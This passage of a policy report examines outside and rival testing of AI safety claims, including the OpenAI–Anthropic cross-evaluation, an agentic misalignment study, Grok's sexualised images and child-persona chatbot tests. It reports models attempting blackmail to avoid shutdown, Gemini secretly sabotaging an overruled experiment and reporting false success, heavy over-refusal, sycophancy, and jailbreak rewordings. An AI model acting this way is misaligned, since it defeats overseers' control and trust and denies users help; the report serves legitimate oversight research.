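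Yet some places may have too many suits. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes suits over industrial stormwater in California as a fee-driven business for a few environmental organisations and even fewer law firms. A law firm that defends companies in stormwater cases wrote it, so it is not neutral, but the incentive to sue for fees is real. Gardner points to another incentive. Settlements often require the polluter to pay for environmental projects, which the groups that sued may oversee. Some economists predicted too much private enforcement and others predicted too little, and both could be right in different places.

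AI campaign groups would have less evidence than water campaigners. A factory's discharge permit sets limits that the company did not choose, and the EPA publishes data on emissions and violations. AI campaigners have neither, so a right to sue companies that break their safety frameworks would probably lead mostly to cases about contradictions between published documents.

### The Volkswagen case

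The Volkswagen emissions scandal began with outsiders who could test the cars themselves. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 drove three diesel cars on ordinary American roads with portable measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

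The group published the results in May 2014 and passed them to the EPA and the California Air Resources Board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's officials then tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Both agencies said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models for sale until the company explained the readings. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised official laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them.

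The outsiders found the discrepancy, but it took official tests and a threat to block sales to make Volkswagen admit the cause, more than a year later. Until then, Volkswagen had an innocent explanation that a non-profit could not disprove, because road tests measured the emissions without showing why they were high.

Rival carmakers could have run the same road test, since anyone can buy a car and fit the equipment. But the official investigation grew out of the non-profit's work, not a rival's complaint. Some rivals had reasons to avoid the subject. In 2021 the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had colluded for five years to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. That case did not concern the cheating software, but it shows that companies which compete for customers may still agree not to compete on safety or cleanliness. Like the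 healthcare whistleblowers, Daimler had a large financial incentive to speak up. It escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement to the Commission, while the other two paid €875 million.

Outsiders can test a released AI model much as the engineers tested the Jetta, by using it under ordinary conditions and comparing the results with the company's claims. They can't do this with a model that is only used internally. Regulators would also have a weaker threat to make than they had against Volkswagen, which needed approval to sell each new model year, because neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

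## AI companies testing and criticising each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results on the same day in August.

### The exchange of 2025

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini are *reasoning models*, which can write out their working before they answer.

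Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models because they would have interrupted the tests. Such safeguards typically include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The exchange therefore measured what the companies had trained into the models, and could not confirm or refute a claim that the finished products were safe.

OpenAI mostly reused tests it already ran on its own models. Anthropic's testing was more exploratory, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report. AI agents built on Claude played the user in thousands of long simulated conversations, and an investigator agent ran 50 open-ended audits of about 100 turns on each model. Researchers also wrote scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny medical care.

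| Behaviour | Tester | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when the user contradicts them | OpenAI | Best of all the models | o3 slightly behind, the others further back |
| Resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers | OpenAI | Mostly robust | o3 and o4-mini mostly robust, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much weaker |
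| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Refused up to 70%, few false answers | Seldom refused, more right and more false answers |
| Breaking promises, sabotaging work or lying about it in simulated tasks | OpenAI | Sonnet 4 did well, Opus 4 with reasoning did badly | o3 did well, o4-mini did badly |
| Helping with dangerous requests | Anthropic | Mostly resisted | o3 mostly resisted, the others often helped |
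| *Sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear | Anthropic | Opus 4 among the worst | GPT-4.1 among the worst, o3 least worrying |
| Refusing when it should have helped | Anthropic | Under 1% for Sonnet 4 | About 4% for o3, the highest rate |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found serious misalignment. However, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also cooperated with simulated users who wanted to buy nuclear material on the dark web. In those tests, the models' standing instructions encouraged them to comply.

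Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 sometimes pushed back on a user's delusions at first but later endorsed them. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* adds that Anthropic's models were more likely than OpenAI's to make spiritual proclamations and discuss consciousness. Every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and strong motive.

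How the models compare on the factual tests depends heavily on which score is used. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of questions about music and a third of those about history. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On a separate set of short factual questions, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

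Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and get half their answers right, but one answers only 30 questions and the other answers all of them. In this invented example, the first model gives 15 false answers and 15 correct ones, while the second gives 50 of each. The first does better on errors and the second on correct answers, so a company that published only one of these scores could choose which model looked better. OpenAI reported both sides of the trade-off.

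OpenAI tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks by putting 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguised versions, and an AI grader scored the answers. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, and the grader failed Opus 4 for replying with lawful screening criteria and a reminder of the Fair Housing Act. The one real weakness that remained was that the Claude models were more willing than o3 to answer a harmful question reworded as a question about the past.

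OpenAI had nothing to gain by explaining away a competitor's bad score. Anthropic likewise reported that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. These are the most credible findings in the exchange, because each company had a reason to leave them out. Anthropic's criticisms of OpenAI's models deserve more caution, because Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations.

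The exchange probably did not change either company's conduct. OpenAI wrote that its newer model, GPT-5, was better on sycophancy, false answers and misuse. But it also said that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities, and it launched GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests ended and before the public read about the faults.

### The second round that fell through

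The two companies came close to a second exchange in 2026, The Information reported that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The agreement would have been legally binding. According to the Chinese news item *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* from 华尔街见闻, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

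OpenAI and Anthropic got as far as drafting contracts before abandoning the deal "for unknown reasons", a phrase quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has suggested a similar arrangement, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has praised the idea. Neither man committed his company to opening its models to rivals.

Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests several reasons why a company might back out. A tester learns where its rival's model breaks, which is commercially valuable. It also collects answers that it could use for *distillation*, training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it of a risk in writing, anyone harmed can show a court that the company knew. Musk said the liability "would be enormous". That prospect would give the company a strong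 reason to heed a rival's warning, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against receiving one. Ehsan argues that a rule binding every company would remove the disadvantage of going first.

### Testing rivals without a deal

Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models on its own. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a comparison of how well its own and rivals' models resisted *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Claude performed best. The comparison also served to advertise the new model, and readers can't tell whether the company would have published it if Claude had done worse than its rivals.

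*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The team included Anthropic staff and a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models. They examined models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. They used Petri, a tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Anthropic has made Petri open-source (Anthropic, *Alignment Science Blog*), so others can run similar tests.

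In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on another model's capacity for introspection, and the project leader overrules it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported a routine success. It admitted this only when the leader asked direct questions.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did. Several interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.

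Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. By the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use, 11 cases in 20 are consistent with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, and none in 20 with a rate of up to about 16%. These ranges do not overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain Gemini's result. The test's design might explain part of it, because the researchers refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led other models to behave the same way. They warn against using the rates to rank models. Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

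Outsiders can check this work unusually well, because the researchers published all 240 transcripts. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the outcomes, which avoids having Claude grade its competitors. But the result did not expose a false safety claim. Google has not published a specification of Gemini's behaviour comparable to those that Anthropic and OpenAI have for their models, so critics have no specific promise to compare Gemini's behaviour with.

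The study is also evidence against the prediction that rivals keep quiet about faults they share. Anthropic's researchers publicised unauthorised behaviour in their own models as well as in other companies' models, as they had done with blackmail in 2025. Anthropic may gain more from a reputation for candour than it loses from the embarrassment.

### Public accusations

Rivals also criticise each other without publishing tests. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. Both posted under their own names. Anyone could confirm that the system card was missing, so it mattered little that the critics worked for competitors.

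Their complaint favoured their employers, whose own records were imperfect. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Marks acknowledged problems with the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google too, but argued that those companies at least did some safety testing and documented it.

xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. The criticism may have hurried it along. But xAI had also just agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which gave it a separate reason to put its paperwork in order. No US law yet required such a report, so American officials had nothing to enforce.

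Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek was much harder to check. In a podcast interview in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out information useful for making bioweapons, and that it had no safeguards against doing so. Amodei did not publish the questions or the scores, or say which version Anthropic had tested. Publishing the questions could be dangerous, but without them outsiders had to rely on a competitor's account. Anthropic was also campaigning for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and evidence that Chinese models were unsafe helped its case. Amodei did say that DeepSeek's models were not yet truly dangerous in this way.

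Others could at least test whether DeepSeek's R1 model refused harmful requests. Researchers at Cisco, a networking company, sent it 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none. Other models shared this weakness, with GPT-4o failing 86% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 96%. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI's work followed from a White House plan, and nothing suggests that Amodei's remarks prompted it. DeepSeek added safety information to its paper on R1, but in response to the journal's peer reviewers.

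In July 2026 the criticism broadened to a whole category of models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The companies made different arguments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. This follows from how open-weight models work, and their supporters agree that developers lose this control, but they see that as a strength because no single company controls who uses the model.

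OpenAI stressed distillation, echoing senior US officials who accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, because much of the evidence would be in the American companies' own usage records. But anyone can test how dangerous an open-weight model is, so the companies were calling for more scrutiny of the models that outsiders can already examine most thoroughly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that researchers can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

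OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who said this could become regulatory capture. But OpenAI also has an open model, and both it and Google signed an industry letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

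Officials were receptive to OpenAI's warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that the government would look into them in the coming weeks. There were then no detailed federal safety standards even for American models. OpenAI was partly repeating what officials had already said, so its warnings would be a poor trigger for enforcement.

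### What a rival cannot test

A company that tests a competitor's closed model does so as a customer, and the competitor can close its account. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and OpenAI's terms had a similar ban. Neither ban prohibited safety testing as such, but thousands of recorded test answers could also be used to train a model. In late July 2025, between the joint tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so OpenAI could continue to test Claude, but only with Anthropic's permission.

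A company that consents to testing can also give the tester deeper access than an ordinary customer gets, for example by relaxing its outer safeguards. But some of Anthropic's tests relied on *prefilling*, where the tester writes the start of the model's answer, and Anthropic could not use it on OpenAI's models even with OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI did not offer it to outsiders.

Testers also know their own models best, and this distorts the results. OpenAI's tests often put its own models at a disadvantage, because its red-teamers had found prompts that worked against those models and then reused the same prompts on Claude. Claude scored well on those tests partly because nobody had searched for its particular weaknesses.

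Testers unfamiliar with a rival's model can also make it look worse than it is. OpenAI tested whether a model acting as a maths tutor would keep the answer from a student who tried to talk it out of the rules. OpenAI's models normally take such rules in a special developer message, which Claude lacks, so OpenAI left the message out to make the comparison fairer. With the message restored, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. A rival that didn't know about the message would have understated how well OpenAI's models follow rules in real products.

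The most serious gap is still before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were in internal testing, according to Perrigo, and OpenAI's own employees did not know about the attack for several days. The abandoned deal covered only released models, so it would not have let Anthropic see the attack.

### Who sets the terms

Rivals are probably the most skilled testers of the models they can access. They already have the tests, the computing power and staff who know where such models tend to fail. For example, OpenAI noticed that o3 was usually explicit in its written reasoning when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 avoided words associated with deception even when deceiving. A monitor that looks for open statements of intent would therefore miss more of Opus 4's lies than of o3's. An outsider who saw only the final answers would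 not have found this difference.

Rivals also bring different ideas about what to test. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in areas OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and spiritual conversation. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation: "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone." OpenAI thought state institutes in the US and Britain could make later exchanges easier to run by standardising the tools.

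The objection to such testing is that the companies also agree on what to leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the models, the tests and the publication date. Their candid results suggest that they did not collude to hide embarrassing findings, but candour can't make up for the questions they left out. For example, neither company examined whether the other was following its safety framework. Ehsan warns that two leading companies could end up certifying each other, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete but would not make models much safer.

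OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They are basing the body on FINRA, through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers. But FINRA answers to the SEC, and the law requires most brokers to join. The AI body would have no such legal backing unless legislators provided it.

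李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would start work at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and define how companies should carry out their voluntary promises. The founders had not settled whether it would run tests itself. The authority would also decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation, and Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be in the first round. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers, who may have little say in the standards. The White House had told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government went further, so their private terms could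 become the starting point for public rules.

These companies do not always want the same rules. Axios reports that in July 2026 Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public results, and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. If a joint body needs both companies' agreement, its standards may be closer to what the less willing company will accept.

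Cooperation between rivals also carries a legal risk. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need an exemption from antitrust law. An agreement to test models is much easier to defend than an agreement to delay them. But if rivals also agreed not to release models that failed the tests, they would be coordinating on what reaches the market, which could expose them to antitrust claims too.

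## Outside tests of AI products in use

Outsiders don't need an agreement with a company to study a product the public already uses. In the winter of 2025–26, they could observe one failure unusually clearly because xAI's chatbot Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, the social network xAI owned.

### Counting Grok's sexualised images

X users could tag Grok's account under someone else's photo and ask it to alter the picture. In December 2025, more and more users asked it to undress people, and requests surged on the 31st, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million Grok images over the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

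The first large measurement was *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report published on 5 January for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and used a Google vision model to describe each one. The model classified 53% of the images as showing people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, and 2% as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed that 2% by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

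Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions as the model. A check that small has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so it would reveal only large errors. The report does not describe its sample as random or make claims about images outside it.

On 22 January a campaign group published the figures that most people now quote, in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The group, known as CCDH, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts: 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children. CCDH then scaled up:

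101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 images of children

The same calculation gives about three million sexualised images in all. Sampling error could move that total by only about 1%. The estimate for children is based on 101 cases and is much less precise, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Misclassification is a bigger worry than chance. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the person was. If the model had misclassified one in 200 of the sexualised adults as a child, it would have produced about 64 false cases, more than half of the 101. The reliability of this number therefore depends heavily on human review, but it isn't clear how much people checked. A CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals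 scale of sexualised images*, while the published table labels the counts as AI-assisted. The model may also have missed children by classifying them as adults, and the 23,000 leaves out an estimated 9,900 cartoon-style images.

| Estimate | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 Dec–1 Jan | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
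| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |

Differences in dates and definitions probably explain most of the gap between 41% and 65%. CCDH's definition covers ordinary beach photos, and the group did not say how many of the people shown had objected or would have. Still, three teams using different methods all found sexualised or scantily dressed people in a very large share of Grok's pictures, and X published no count of its own.

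Later publications overstated the original findings. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure was the middle of a range, not a minimum, and it rested on a judgement that the people shown looked like children in revealing clothes, not on a legal classification. AI Forensics also made mistakes in its later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The brief describes people "18 years old or younger" as under 18. It also presents 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok as 50,000 requests for images, although the first report had found that only a quarter or somewhat more were requests. A company fighting a case would look for mistakes like these.

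### When the authorities acted, and on what evidence

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until the 9th to explain itself. Other authorities followed within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Evidence it mentioned publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its Grok documents until the end of the year | None of the groups' figures |
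| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act | "Widespread reports" |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI | News reports and an unnamed analysis of 20,000 images |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms | None of the groups' figures |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry under the GDPR | Media reports |

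CCDH's estimate came too late to prompt the British or Californian investigations. It was published four days before the Commission opened formal proceedings, but the Commission had already been collecting evidence for two weeks. AI Forensics published its findings on the day Ofcom first wrote to X, after victims and journalists had been complaining for days.

Outside testing came closest to triggering enforcement in California. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in his announcement that more than half of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, which matches Bouchaud's result. But he also referred to an "avalanche of reports", so the analysis probably strengthened a case that the press had started. In France, prosecutors acted on 2 January after two members of parliament raised the matter.

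Outside measurements may count for more at a later stage. Under the DSA, X must assess the risks its service creates, and a regulator can ask whether X took account of outside evidence. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) notes that the Commission provisionally faulted Meta for not adequately considering external evidence about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. CCDH published the article on its website and has an interest in that reading, but the article describes a published finding. If the Commission treats X the same way, X will have to explain why it ignored studies like these.

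### What xAI changed

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. A week later it said the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. AI Forensics measured again and found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the share, so xAI had probably tightened its filters as well. The group also objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

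No authority had found a breach when X made these changes. The first came a day before Ofcom's deadline, and the second after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether. Pressure seems to have worked quickly here, perhaps because X saw that it might lose access to whole countries.

It worked less well out of public view. Conger and colleagues reported that the new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. That fits the prediction that companies under close watch will move risky activity to where outsiders can't see it, although xAI may have fixed only the part that caused the outcry.

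Outsiders could then learn about the private product only by using it themselves. In January, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. Rival chatbots refused similar requests, which suggests that such a safeguard was feasible.

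In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026).

### Where the cases stand

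Eleven months on, Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding. On 3 February it decided that xAI itself lay outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, so Ofcom could not pursue the standalone Grok for generating illegal images. It could still investigate X, and in February and March it ran its own audit of Grok on X from accounts it controlled, much as an outside researcher would.

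Through its legal powers, Ofcom also found a fault not directly connected with the reports about Grok. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed the fault at once, and on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, which is far more than any penalty under California's SB 53.

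The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. The case may produce the clearest ruling on a safety claim. Vergnolle read X's three yearly risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics also believes that xAI committed to identifying risks of this kind when it signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and asked the AI Office to investigate. The EU has since passed a ban on AI "nudification" tools that takes effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that the ban will help more than enforcing the old rules would.

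*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now the parent of X and xAI, on 23 November. By then, California had given no public update on its investigation since January. Virginia accuses the companies of falsely telling consumers that they had protection from abuse, and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. It also alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users. The company called such images "abhorrent" and said that people who try to create them should face prosecution.

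A count of images cannot settle whether xAI acted on purpose, because it does not show what the staff knew or why the filters failed. Even a larger sample would not have revealed the size of Grok's safety team. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that the team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Testers who pose as children

Most chatbot conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can sample them as CCDH sampled Grok's pictures, and researchers pose as users instead. For *Fake Friend*, a test of ChatGPT published in August 2025, CCDH staff opened accounts as three 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When the chatbot refused, they could often get an answer by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. They then sent 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's developer interface and rated 53% of the 1,200 replies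 harmful.

That figure is less precise than a sample of 1,200 replies would suggest, because a model tends to answer the same prompt in the same way. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the replies were independent, but about 13 points if the model always answered each prompt the same way, since there would then be only 60 separate observations. The developer interface can also lack safeguards that the ChatGPT app has, so the rate may be different for a teenager using the app.

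ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two US campaign groups, tested Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Adults using children's accounts talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours and logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The testers chose the characters, steered the conversations and decided what counted as harmful.

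The psychiatrist Andrew Clark (2025) ran a smaller test with stricter scoring. He posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten therapy and companion bots, and proposed two bad ideas as each teenager. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, but none supported a wish to try cocaine. An average failure rate thus combines very different dangers, and readers need the individual results to interpret it.

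On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and xAI, to explain how they protect young users of companion chatbots. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. The Character.AI test came out on 3 September, and the press was reporting the FTC's plans by the next day, so the test is very unlikely to have caused the inquiry. *Fake Friend* came out early enough to have prompted it, but the FTC's announcement mentions neither test. In her statement, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak cited reports of alarming conversations with young users and of warnings from companies' own employees. The tests probably added to the alarm, along with parents' accounts of suicides and a leaked Meta document that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children.

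The FTC asked how the companies measure harm before and after release, how they approve characters and how they make money from children's attention. The testers could not get this information.

### Are the prompts realistic?

Companies usually answer these tests by saying that real people don't behave like the testers. When testers at the Wall Street Journal posed as teenagers and drew Meta's chatbots into sexual role-play in early 2025, Meta called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It said sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to users under 18 over 30 days.

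Meta was right that a test does not measure how often users come to harm. The number of harmful replies depends on three things:

harmful replies = *N* × *q* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of conversations, *q* is the share that resemble the test, and *f* is the failure rate in those conversations. Outsiders estimate only *f*. With 100 million conversations and CCDH's 53% failure rate, there would be 53,000 harmful replies if one conversation in 1,000 resembled the test, but 530 if one in 100,000 did. The company holds the records needed to calculate *q*, and outsiders can't verify a figure like Meta's 0.02%.

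A low *q* is also a weak defence for a product this popular. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people a week. A test about suicide is therefore realistic even if such conversations are rare. If a company has promised that its chatbot will never do something, one well-documented failure is enough to disprove the claim. Meta itself restricted sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors after the newspaper shared its findings.

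The objection is stronger when testers need elaborate tricks or report only their worst transcript. It has no force in the Grok case, where ordinary users wrote the prompts and "Put her in a bikini" was enough.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Testers often have to do what a company's terms forbid, such as asking for dangerous content or collecting posts automatically. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, into sexualised images made without consent. X had already sued CCDH in 2023 over its data collection. The DSA gives researchers some rights to platform data, and the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing them. Those rights do not extend to chatbots in general.

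In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue over good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules on disclosure and privacy. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Because companies cannot easily tell researchers from abusers who claim to be researchers, the paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, and that companies let suspended researchers appeal.

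A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), dealt with how people report the faults they find. Software companies have long accepted reports of security holes, but someone who finds a chatbot encouraging self-harm may have nowhere to send the evidence, because that is not a security hole. The paper proposed disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security, a standard report form with steps to reproduce the flaw, and a shared centre to pass each report to every company it might affect. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

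Companies have adopted these proposals only in part. After seeing a draft of the first paper, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue so that it also covered research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that other companies can adopt. Anthropic pays for certain jailbreaks. But Google's AI reward scheme of October 2025 excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, which Google told users to report through the product itself. A researcher who did so would have no shared record of the flaw and no way to know whether a rival's model had it too.

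A company's promise also cannot protect a tester from the criminal law. Someone who tests whether Grok will produce a sexual image of a child could commit a crime if it does. This is one reason to sample pictures that other people have made, as CCDH and AI Forensics did, though researchers must still handle illegal material with care. In November 2025 the British government proposed legal protection for authorised child-protection groups and AI developers to test whether models can produce such images.

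## Checking published safety promises against conduct

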